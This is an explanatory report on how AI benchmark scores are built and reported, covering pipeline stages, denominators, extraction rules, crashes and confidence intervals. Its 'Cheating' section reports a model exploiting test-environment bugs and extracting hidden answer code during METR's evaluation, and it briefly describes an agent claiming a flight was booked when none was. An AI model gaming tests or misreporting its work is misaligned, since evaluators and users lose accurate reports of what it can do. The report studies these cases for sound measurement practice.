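# How to report an AI benchmark score, and when scores from different benchmarks can be compared

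## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks used to measure what AI systems can do and to compare them. Developers quote benchmark results when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and researchers and governments use them to track progress. The result usually appears as a single figure, such as "71%", beside a model's name. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together at a certain time. Readers tend to treat the figure as a property of the model alone, but it can change when the instrument or protocol changes, even if the model stays the same.

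An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark. A *run* is one attempt by a system at one item, so 500 items with three attempts at each make 1,500 runs. The *harness* is the software that prompts the model, gives it any tools it may use and collects its output. Evaluators may grade that output with an answer key or software tests. For free-text answers, they often use a *judge*, a language model that grades another system's output. The *scalar score* is the single number that summarises the graded results. Terminology varies between publications. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "test item" for an item, "trial" for a run and "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations.

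In many benchmarks, the "system" being tested is now an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a row on an agent leaderboard describes a configuration: the model, the prompts and control logic around it, its tools, the rule for when it stops, the grader and the budget. A claim about the model alone would need a study that tests several models in several such configurations. An engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also distinguishes two things that can be graded: the transcript, which is the full record of a run, and the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, a flight-booking agent may report that a flight is booked when the database contains no reservation, and a grader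 that reads only the agent's message will miss the failure.

### One answer, five stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the route from questions to score as a nested formula. Without the subscripts that mark the particular benchmark, it is

$$S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

where $m$ is the model and $S(m)$ its score. The formula reads from the inside outwards, and each stage works only on what the stage before it passed on. One answer from the audit, by Meta's model Llama-3.3, shows what happens at each letter.

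$D$ is the dataset, which consists of the items and their reference answers. The item here comes from CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber threat intelligence. It describes one known software vulnerability, and the task is to name the general type of weakness behind it by its number in a public catalogue. The reference answer is CWE-79, cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser. It is easy to overlook that a benchmark's name often doesn't determine which items were used. The paper on SecBench, another benchmark in the audit, reports 47,910 questions. Its developers released 3,000, and Berriche and colleagues scored only the 661 English multiple-choice ones. Reference answers can also be wrong. The audit flagged questions on which most models' answers differed from the key. An automated checker with access to search reviewed 998 of these and confirmed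 that the key was wrong on 238. This 23.8% error rate applies only to the flagged questions it reviewed and can't be used as an estimate for the benchmarks as a whole.

$P$ is the prompt specification, which turns an item into the text the model receives. For this item, the text cast the model as an expert in threat intelligence and required the last line of the response to contain only the catalogue number. $P$ also includes any worked examples the benchmark supplies and the chat formatting that separates instructions from questions.

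$I$ is inference, the step in which the model writes its response. Its settings include the decoding method (whether the software always takes the most probable next word fragment or picks at random among likely ones), the maximum output length, and any stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the response as soon as it appears. In one response, Llama-3.3 began well and called the vulnerability a classic example of CWE-79, but then it got stuck in a loop of proposing and rejecting other numbers and never produced the final line.

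$E$ is extraction and scoring, where a response becomes a graded result. The audit used a judge, GPT-5.4, with a fixed *judge prompt*, the instructions and grading criteria that a judge receives. The judge had to extract the answer that the model had actually given, without repairing or inferring anything, and return a verdict of correct or incorrect. It found no final answer and returned "incorrect". Other scoring rules were possible. CTI-Bench's own script takes the last catalogue number anywhere in the response, so it would have graded whichever number the loop ended on. A rule that looked for the right number anywhere in the text would have marked the response correct.

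$A$ is aggregation, which combines the graded results. The verdict on Llama-3.3's answer is one of 1,000 in its task, so it counts for a tenth of a percentage point of the task's score. That task is one of five that the audit scored in CTI-Bench. The five aren't all scored the same way. One is scored by how far a predicted severity rating is from the true one, so lower is better, and another allows partial credit. Berriche and colleagues left both out of their benchmark-level average. Someone else might have converted them to a common scale and included them, which would have produced a different score for the same benchmark.

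For the four stages after the dataset, the audit lists nine settings that an evaluator has to fix:

| Stage | Settings |
|---|---|
| Prompt ($P$) | prompt template; chat formatting |
| Inference ($I$) | decoding; maximum output length; stop sequences |
| Extraction and scoring ($E$) | extraction rule; scoring rule; treatment of invalid answers in the denominator |
| Aggregation ($A$) | aggregation rule |

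The denominator is the set of cases among which successes are counted. It appears under $E$ because unreadable answers are kept or dropped before any averaging.

Other groups cut the process differently. Epoch AI, in *why benchmarking is hard*, uses two parts, the benchmark's set-up and the access to the model, where the second includes such things as which company's servers the evaluator calls. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* has a formula of its own:

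$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the observed result and $\theta_{m,t}$ is the underlying ability of model $m$ at date $t$. The function $h$ belongs to version $v$ of benchmark $b$, and $p$, $r$ and $j$ are the prompting protocol, the resource budget and the judge. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the part of a result that would differ on a repeat. This variation, which the five-stage formula leaves implicit, is hard to remove. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that switches off random choice between words, because of details such as how a provider batches requests.

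### How the cybersecurity audit worked

Berriche and colleagues tested how much the stages of the five-stage formula matter in practice. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 scored questions in total. Two of the models were proprietary (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general models whose weights anyone can download, and four had been specialised for security work by their developers.

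One study reconstructed the pipelines of eight benchmarks from their documentation and again from their released code, then compared the two versions on nine settings per benchmark. Of the 72 entries, the documentation omitted 36, and in 8 more the documentation and the released material did not define the same behaviour. The other 28 matched. People who rerun one of these benchmarks from its paper therefore have to choose some settings themselves, usually without knowing which choices differ from the original team's.

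The audit then looked for *failure modes*, recurring features of the procedure that can change a model's score without any change in its capability. It found 15 kinds across all five stages. Berriche and colleagues checked every benchmark for every kind and found 34 of the 120 possible combinations, with at least two in each benchmark. In some cases, a single choice about denominators or run settings moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Standardising the pipelines also changed the models' ranking.

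How they measured such effects matters for how far to trust them. In *re-scoring*, they kept the stored outputs and applied a different rule at a later stage, for instance another way to extract the answer. The model's text is identical in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the rule. In *re-generation*, they changed something earlier, such as the prompt or the length limit, and had the model answer again. The new score then reflects the changed setting by way of new responses, and a little of the difference could be chance, since the audit did not estimate how much scores vary across repeated generations. (Chance is not a serious explanation for an 80-point jump. It could be for a two-point one.)

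For failures in the questions or the answer key, Berriche and colleagues inspected the dataset directly. For multiple-choice questions, they also compared two ways of getting a model's answer, using either the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to the options A to D. Where they couldn't make a controlled comparison, they used the gap between the affected model's score and the median score of the unaffected models, and labelled it as such. This is weaker evidence because the models may also differ in ability.

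An evaluator who stores the raw outputs can later test any change to extraction, scoring or aggregation without querying the model again. Without those outputs, every such test requires new runs, which may no longer be possible for a model accessed through a company's interface, because the company can change the model without changing its name.

The audit covers only security, where many answers have a fixed format that makes failures easy to detect. Berriche and colleagues expect that mechanical failures such as bad length limits may occur in other fields, but they did not test this.

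### Estimate and estimand

Recording every setting does not establish what a score measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to provoke undesirable behaviour, where the usual score is the share of attacks that succeed. The paper uses a distinction from statistics between the *estimate*, which is the number a study obtains, and the *estimand*, which is the quantity the estimate should approximate.

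Their example is a medical trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one, and three years later 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. The claim that more patients survived in the second group is descriptive, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that survival would also be higher among future patients is inferential, and depends on the size of the trial and on who took part. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and depends on whether three-year survival is what "superior" ought to mean, given side effects and perhaps cost.

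Now suppose the researchers had compared *two*-year survival under the new treatment with *three*-year survival under the standard one. In symbols, this compares $\mathbb{E}[Y^T(2)]$ with $\mathbb{E}[Y^C(3)]$, where $Y(K)$ is 1 if a patient is alive after $K$ years and 0 if not, $T$ and $C$ mark the new and the standard treatment, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the patient population. Even if the two treatments worked equally well, the new one would tend to look better, because its patients had one year less in which to die. A larger trial would estimate both quantities more precisely, but they would still be the wrong ones to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that a reasonable medical study would make such a comparison, but they find that comparisons of attack success rates commonly make the equivalent mistake.

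For an ordinary benchmark, the most modest estimand beyond the items themselves is performance on further items of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out what connects the two. The estimate is the average error on the $n$ items in the test, and the estimand is the expected error over the distribution that the items come from:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

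where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an item, $y_i$ its reference answer and $\ell$ the metric that gives each response its error. The first approximates the second if the test data are independent of the model (so the developer did not train on them), if the items are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them. A benchmark that takes ten questions from the same document already strains the second condition.

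The same set of runs can be used to estimate several quantities, or estimands. Huang gives the example of two leading submissions to SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from real code repositories. The submissions had success rates of 0.792 and 0.788 on 500 tasks, a difference of two tasks. Comparing these rates shows which submission solved more of the 500 tasks. Giving every repository equal weight, regardless of how many tasks it supplied, would estimate a different quantity, and the other submission might then score higher.

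Most readers want to use a score to judge more than performance on the benchmark's own questions. The chapter *Validity*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, describes a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, which people take as evidence of strong reasoning. That conclusion extends the result to other wordings, other formats and real use. The chapter also imagines a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change when it is rerun. Its items came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site, so the scores measure memory even though they are reproducible.

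The grader creates another gap between the score and the estimand, because the estimand depends on the true criterion of success but the pipeline contains only a judge that stands in for it. Chouldechova and colleagues write $s$ for the true criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy, and $J$ for the judge. Both return 1 or 0 for each response.

### A constructed example

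The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a system attempts 400 coding tasks, once each. Of the 400 runs, 228 pass and 20 return nothing that can be graded.

In the formula, $D$ is the 400 tasks, and the 20 empty runs are cases where $I$ passed nothing usable to $E$. The evaluator still has to decide how to treat those runs. The evaluator also has to choose the estimand, which could be the system's success on these 400 tasks, on other tasks like them, or on the work that a particular team of programmers wants to hand over.

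## Define what is counted, and over which cases

In the constructed example, 228 of the 400 runs pass and 20 return nothing gradable. The score is 228/400 = 57.0% if the evaluator counts the 20 empty runs and 228/380 = 60.0% if the evaluator leaves them out. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the share of all runs that passed, while the second gives the share that passed among runs that returned something to grade.

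The numerator depends on the *event*, which is the outcome the evaluator is looking for, such as a solved task. The score goes from 57.0% to 60.0% only because the denominator changes, and the same 228 runs count as passes in both cases. If the evaluator also accepted solutions that fail one minor test, the event would change, and the numerator would rise while the denominator stayed at 400.

### The event

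Coding benchmarks usually count only full success, meaning that every test passes. This is easy to interpret and suits work where a half-finished result is useless. On hard tasks, though, nearly every system may score zero, so the score can't distinguish a system that almost succeeds from one that makes no progress.

Partial credit can separate methods that would tie if only fully correct answers counted. Tasks in OpenRCA, a benchmark on finding the causes of failures in cloud software, require one or more of the faulty component, the reason and the time, and an answer's score is the fraction it gets right. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran three published diagnosis methods on OpenRCA. On one of its four systems, the methods scored 0.057, 0.051 and 0.038 with partial credit, but all three scored exactly zero when only fully correct answers counted. The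 ranking on that system therefore came entirely from partly correct answers. It matters mainly to engineers who can act on such answers, for example by using the right component without knowing the right time. An average partial-credit score can also hide very different results, since 0.5 could come from solving half the tasks completely or from getting half of every task right.

Scoring also requires deciding which answers count as partly right. In the threat-intelligence benchmark CTI-Bench, one task is to identify the hacking group behind a campaign. For one campaign, the reference answer was SideCopy, and Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe, which the benchmark's script treats as a related group. Berriche and colleagues found that the model got 22 of the 50 questions right (44%) under strict scoring and 35 (70%) with credit for related groups. The benchmark's developers released both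 rules without saying which is official.

In safety benchmarks the event is often something harmful, and an evaluator may count a run as harmful if any step in it was. That makes sense where one bad step does the damage, such as deleting a customer's database. It also makes the score depend on how long the runs are. If each step has the same probability $q$ of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful step in a run of $k$ steps is

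$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1%, this is about 10% for runs of 10 steps and just under 40% for runs of 50. An agent that runs for longer would look more dangerous even if it behaved no worse at each step. Real steps are rarely independent, so the formula is only a guide, but it is a good reason to publish the typical run length beside such a score.

An agent can succeed and cause harm in the same run, for example by passing every test but deleting unrelated files. Reporting separate rates for success and harm, each over the same 400 runs, is clearer than subtracting one from the other. The rate of broken tests has a different denominator, which is the number of tests that passed before the run.

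### The unit

The cases in a denominator can be items, runs, turns in a conversation, or whole conversations. Suppose testers hold 100 conversations of 10 turns each with a chatbot, and 50 of its 1,000 replies are harmful. The rate per turn is 5%. The rate per conversation, meaning the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, could be anything from 5%, if five conversations contained ten harmful replies each, to 50%, if 50 conversations contained one each. Estimating how many users will see a harmful reply requires the rate per conversation, while planning the workload of moderators who read individual replies requires the rate per turn.

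Items and runs come apart in a less obvious way. With several attempts per item, an evaluator can either pool all the runs or work out a rate for each item and then average the rates. The two methods agree as long as every item has the same number of runs. Now suppose there are two tasks with three attempts each. The system passes all three attempts at one task. On the other, two attempts crash and the third fails. If the evaluator leaves out the crashes, the pooled rate is 3/4 = 75%, while the average of the two tasks' rates is 50%. Leaving out the crashed runs gave the easier task more weight in the pooled figure. (Counting an item as solved if any attempt passes is a different event, which usually gives a higher score than either.)

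In the constructed example, each task has one run, so the 400 can stand for either.

### The extraction rule

An event such as "the model chose the right answer" still needs a rule for finding the chosen answer in the text. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, comes with three such rules for its multiple-choice questions. Exact match accepts a response only if it consists of the right letter and nothing else. Prefix match accepts it if it begins with the right letter. The third rule uses a pattern search to pull an option letter out of longer text. Berriche and colleagues applied all three to the same stored outputs, with these results for four of the ten models:

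| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged, a small model specialised for security, often gives the right letter and then continues in prose. It loses almost every point under exact match and none under prefix match. The denominator is the same in every column, so the whole difference comes from what counts as a correct answer. For GPT-OSS, none of the rules recovers many right answers, and 25.5% is about what guessing among four options would give. A better extraction rule wouldn't have helped much. When Berriche and colleagues had GPT-OSS answer again under standardised settings, it scored between 80.5% and 90.2% on the benchmark's five tasks.

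Exact match is a reasonable rule if a program will read the answers and any extra text would break it, because following the format is then part of the task. But the audit found that none of its eight benchmarks is meant to measure format-following, so for those benchmarks a rule that ignores formatting gives a score closer to the estimand.

### The ambiguity rate

Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, found a similar problem in FLARE, a suite of financial tasks. On many of these tasks, FLARE's scoring code searches the model's output for one of the permitted answers. If the output contains several, the code takes the one that comes first in the benchmark's list of options. The general evaluation software from which FLARE's developers built their code takes the one that appears first in the output. On identical outputs, the two rules gave accuracies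 up to 42 percentage points apart.

The problem often starts when a model repeats the question. A model asked whether a share price will rise or fall may begin by writing that it needs to determine whether the price will rise or fall. That sentence contains both permitted answers, and FLARE's code records "rise" even though the model has not answered yet.

Cao and colleagues propose a simple test of how far a score depends on the extraction rule. The *ambiguity rate*, $M$, is the share of outputs that contain two or more permitted answers. Let $S_i$ be the set of permitted answers that occur in output $i$. The test covers every extraction rule that returns a member of $S_i$ when there is one and returns nothing when $S_i$ is empty. If $S_i$ has a single member, all such rules return it. If it is empty, they all return nothing. They can disagree only on outputs with at least two candidates,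 so the accuracies under any two of these rules, $A$ and $B$, satisfy

$$|\text{acc}_A-\text{acc}_B|\le M$$

If $M$ is 2%, switching between these rules can't move the score by more than two points. If $M$ is 60%, switching might change the score a lot or hardly at all. Computing $M$ takes one pass over the stored outputs and doesn't require the answer key.

The evaluator can use the answer key to narrow this down. An ambiguous output that doesn't contain the right answer is wrong under every rule, so the rules can only differ on *contested* outputs, which contain the right answer and at least one other. The lowest accuracy that any of these rules could give is therefore the share of outputs that contain only the right answer, and the highest is the share that contain it at all. In an invented example with 1,000 outputs, 500 contain only the right answer, 200 are contested, and 50 contain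 several wrong answers. The ambiguity rate is 25%, but the accuracy must lie between 50% and 70%.

In FLARE this range was sometimes wide enough to reverse a conclusion. On a task where models classify financial statements by sentiment, always giving the most common answer would score 59.5%. Four of the seven models that Cao and colleagues tested scored below that under one of the two rules and above it under the other.

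A low ambiguity rate is reassuring only if most outputs contain an answer. A model that never names a permitted answer has an ambiguity rate of zero, because every rule gives the same result on its outputs. Of 46 combinations of model, task and prompt format, ten gave identical results under every rule in the family, but in four of those ten almost no output was readable. Cao and colleagues therefore report $M$ together with *coverage*, the share of outputs from which a rule can read an answer.

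In one of their cases, rules outside the family that the test covers gave badly wrong scores. A small DeepSeek model had to rate 200 loan applicants, and none of its outputs named a permitted answer. Every rule in the family gives it 0%. The general evaluation software, which falls back on searching for a single letter, found an "A" in codes such as A11 that describe the applicants and gave the model 65.5%. FLARE's own code for this task fills in "good" when it finds nothing. It gave the model 66.0%, the same score as always guessing "good", because that is the correct label for 66.0% of the applicants.

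These experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and outputs of at most 128 tokens (word fragments). Larger models tend to follow answer formats more reliably, as GPT-5.4's three nearly equal scores on RedSage-Bench suggest, so this much ambiguity may be less common among them.

### Runs without a usable answer

Let $c$ be the number of successes, $v$ the number of runs with a readable answer, and $n$ the number of attempts. Then

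$$\frac{c}{n}=\frac{v}{n}\times\frac{c}{v}$$

The score over all attempts is the coverage times the score over readable answers. In the constructed example, this is 95% × 60.0% = 57.0%. The two scores are close when coverage is high, but when it is very low, readers can infer almost nothing about one from the other.

CTI-Bench's task of naming the weakness behind a vulnerability is the extreme case. The released script drops responses in which it finds no catalogue number. It kept only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct, so it reports 2/2 = 100.0%. Dividing by all attempts gives 2/1,000 = 0.2%. Neither figure measures how well the model can do the task. It scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues reran it under their standardised pipeline. Dividing by all attempts is more cautious, but it can't correct for a faulty run. Reporting the coverage, the 0.2% of responses that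 were scored, would have warned readers about both figures.

*Unreadable answers* should usually count as failures, because a user would have received nothing usable. Excluding them also lets a system score higher by giving no readable answer to hard questions. Excluding them is easier to justify when the prompt or the extraction rule caused the problem and the aim is to estimate ability, but fixing the cause and rerunning the items is better.

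If the score is an average error, counting an unreadable answer as a failure means choosing a number for it. One AthenaBench task asks models to assess how severe a vulnerability is. Its score is

$$100\times\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\text{MAD}}{7.7}\right)$$

where MAD is the mean absolute deviation of the predicted severity from the true one. The released script leaves out unreadable predictions. Berriche and colleagues put them back with the maximum deviation of 10. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points and by as much as 85.4 points for Gemma-4, which fell to zero. Part of that drop comes from the size of the penalty. A mean deviation of 7.7 already brings the score to zero, so charging 10 for an unreadable prediction costs more than giving it no credit. If half of a model's predictions were perfect and the other half unreadable, the mean deviation would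 be 5 and the score about 35, whereas zero credit for the unreadable half would give 50.

How to count a *crash* depends on whose software failed. The script for SecEval, another benchmark in the audit, limits responses to five tokens, but the service through which Berriche and colleagues called GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The script stored the error messages as answers, found option letters in some of them by accident, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. The evaluator should fix a crash like this and rerun the test. If a rerun is impossible, excluding the affected runs and stating their number is fairer than blaming the model. But if an agent's own code crashes, its users would experience the same crash, so the run counts as a failure. Following this logic, Berriche and colleagues exclude a question if their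 judge fails but count it as wrong if the model's answer is empty.

Some crashes do not show up in the coverage. Hu and colleagues found that one diagnosis method stopped working under a newer version of a software library but reported no error. In all 30 cases they tested, it returned its inputs in the order of the columns in the data file, which looks like a complete ranking of suspects. They caught the failure by comparing the method's rankings with the column order.

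*Timeouts* count as failures when the time limit is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure, for instance when a team needs a patch within the hour. If a busy server slowed the run down, the evaluator should repeat it. Excluding timeouts risks leaving an easier set of cases, because hard tasks tend to take longer. Reporting the number of timeouts separately helps readers who would be willing to wait longer.

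How to count *refusals* depends most on the event being measured. Someone choosing a coding assistant should count a refused task as unsolved. A researcher who wants to know what a model could do without its safeguards learns little from a refusal and may exclude it, but the result then covers only the requests the model attempted. In a benchmark that measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, a refusal is the desired outcome and belongs in the denominator as a case where the model did not comply.

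Keeping crashed runs in the denominator lowers a success rate, which is cautious, but on a harm benchmark it lowers the harm rate, which makes an unreliable system look safer. Suppose a system receives 400 harmful requests, gives 40 harmful answers and crashes 100 times. Its rate of harmful answers is 40/400 = 10.0% with the crashes in the denominator and 40/300 = 13.3% without them.

Because these choices depend on the purpose, the safest thing to publish is the counts themselves. For the constructed example, they are:

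| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 228 |
| Failed at least one test | 152 |
| Returned nothing gradable | 20 |
| Attempted | 400 |

From this table, a reader can calculate the score with the missing runs included, 228/400 = 57.0%, or excluded, 228/(228 + 152) = 60.0%. Excluding them amounts to assuming that the 20 missing runs would have passed as often as the rest. If all 20 had passed, the score would have been 248/400 = 62.0%, so the full score must lie between 57.0% and 62.0%. For Gemma-4 on the CTI-Bench task, the same limits are 0.2% and 100%, so the results barely narrow down the score. Where runs are missing for several reasons, each reason should have its own row.

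### Cheating

A run in which the system cheats still produces a result, often a pass. The non-profit METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

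The score in question was the 50% time horizon. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the estimated time that people need for tasks which the AI agent completes half the time. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
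| Drop from the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Scoring the runs as successes instead of failures changes the event being counted, because a pass by a forbidden route now qualifies. Dropping the runs changes the denominator, and it also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

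Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the score is meant to show whether the model can do the work, because an answer obtained by cheating is no evidence of that. It may still underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Dropping the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but can remove the hardest tasks, as it did here. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets past the grader, which few users want to know. Readers learn more from all three scores and the number of cheating runs than from any one score. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so the cheating rate reflects the test conditions as well as the model.

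Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, has a stricter policy. Under its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*, a run scores zero for "reward hacking", which means exploiting a loophole such as finding the solution on the internet. "Cheating" is a separate offence, for which the organisers remove the whole submission. Much of what METR calls cheating would be reward hacking under Terminal-Bench's definitions, so two policies on "cheating" may cover different behaviour. Terminal-Bench also requires a step-by-step record of every passing run. A pass alone doesn't show how the agent achieved it, and a policy on cheating can be applied only to the cases that someone detects.

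### When the choice matters little

Changing the denominator or the event doesn't always change a comparison. Hu and colleagues recalculated scores under different rules for three families of benchmarks on diagnosing software failures. On OpenRCA, they made 12 comparisons, each between two published methods on a single system. Scoring only the valid outputs didn't change the leader in any of them. The other two rules affected the outcome only where the difference was already close to zero. Giving equal weight to each type of fault that the systems share changed the sign of three differences, all with intervals that included zero. Counting only fully correct answers turned four differences into exact ties.

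Low coverage alone did not change the ranking on OpenRCA's Telecom system either. The method ε-Diagnosis gave valid outputs in only 19 of 51 cases and scored 0.046 over all 51. Dividing by only the valid cases would raise its score to about 0.12, still well below the other two methods' scores of 0.183 and 0.193.

The outcome was different for TraceRCA, which crashed on 17 of the 90 cases in a test from another of the benchmark families. Its published accuracy was 0.66. Hu and colleagues could reproduce the published results only by dropping the 17 crashes, although the benchmark paper defines accuracy over all cases. Over all 90, TraceRCA scores 0.533. Another method, CIRCA, scores 0.544 on the same 90 cases, so CIRCA is slightly ahead if crashes count as failures and 11 points behind if they are dropped. Readers can't tell this from the published 0.66 alone, but they could work it out if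 they also knew that only 73 of the 90 outputs were valid.

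## Attach an interval, and say what it covers

If the evaluator in the constructed example repeated the test, the score would probably not be exactly 57.0% again. An *interval* is a range that expresses this uncertainty. Its width should depend on whether a repeat would use the same 400 tasks or 400 new tasks of the same kind. The score would vary more with new tasks, because the new set might be easier or harder than the old one.

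### These items, or all items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 2026) distinguishes two estimands. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

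If the system always gave the same answer to the same task, it would score 57.0% on every repeat of the 400 tasks, and the evaluator would know its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because the 400 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that someone could have written.

An interval for benchmark accuracy makes sense if the items matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test with published questions or a set of important open problems in mathematics (both examples are from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). In most evaluations, though, people want to learn about an ability beyond the particular questions, so they need an interval for generalized accuracy.

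"All items like them" is a slightly vague population. Few benchmarks are random samples from a defined collection. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, for instance, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They took every free problem from a certain period, so they call it an idealisation to treat the problems as a random draw from a larger population. An interval for generalized accuracy depends on this idealisation, and it doesn't show how the system would do on problems of a different kind.

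### The standard error of a score

Let a task's result be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $p$ be the probability that the system passes a randomly drawn task. The average result is $p$. A pass lies $1-p$ above this average and a fail lies $p$ below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

If the results are independent, their variances add up, and the total number of passes in $n$ tasks has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The *standard error* is the square root of what remains, with the observed score $\hat p$ in place of the unknown $p$:

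$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 228 passes in 400 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.57\times0.43/400}=0.0248$, or about 2.5 percentage points. According to the *central limit theorem*, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval is therefore 57.0% ± 4.9 points, or about 52% to 62%. Halving the width would take four times as many tasks, because the number of tasks is under a square root.

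The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If many evaluators each drew their own 400 tasks and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true value. The share of intervals that actually contain it is the method's *coverage*, and statisticians judge a method largely by how close its coverage is to 95%.

These formulas are much older than language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collected them for language model evaluations, and most later work on the subject builds on that paper. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. Many benchmark developers still don't do this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

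### Tasks that come in groups

The derivation assumed independent results. Suppose instead that the 400 tasks come from 40 code repositories, ten from each. A system that handles one repository's structure well will tend to pass several of its tasks, so results from the same repository tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures this similarity. It is 0 if two results from the same repository are no more alike than two from different repositories, and 1 if all results within each repository are the same.

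With correlated results, the variance of the total has an extra term of $\rho\,p(1-p)$ for every task paired with another task in its group. In groups of $m$, each task has $m-1$ such partners, so the variance of the score becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\times\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, it is $1+9\times0.1=1.9$. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.9}$, from 2.5 to 3.4 points, and the interval widens to about 50% to 64%. The 400 tasks contain as much information as about 210 independent tasks.

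Real groups vary in size, and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Miller's clustered standard error handles both problems by adding up the deviations from the average score within each group before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}D_c^2}$$

To get $D_c$, the evaluator subtracts the average score from the score on each question in group $c$ and adds up the differences. If the system tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, these differences mostly have the same sign, so $D_c$ is far from zero and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly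 changed.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured an extreme case using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. For a small mathematics model, the correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The simple interval had nearly the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. More variants per template would hardly have helped, since going from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

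The correlation is far lower on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories. Qiu found a median of 0.034 across 129 submissions. Even so, the standard deviation of the score on 40 tasks was 9.0 points when they all came from two repositories and 7.1 points when Qiu drew them at random from the whole benchmark. A small subset should therefore cover as many repositories as possible.

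### Differences between items and differences between runs

A score can vary because the evaluator might have picked other items, or because the system might have answered the same items differently. Let $p_i$ be the system's probability of passing item $i$. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a score on $N$ items with $R$ runs each as

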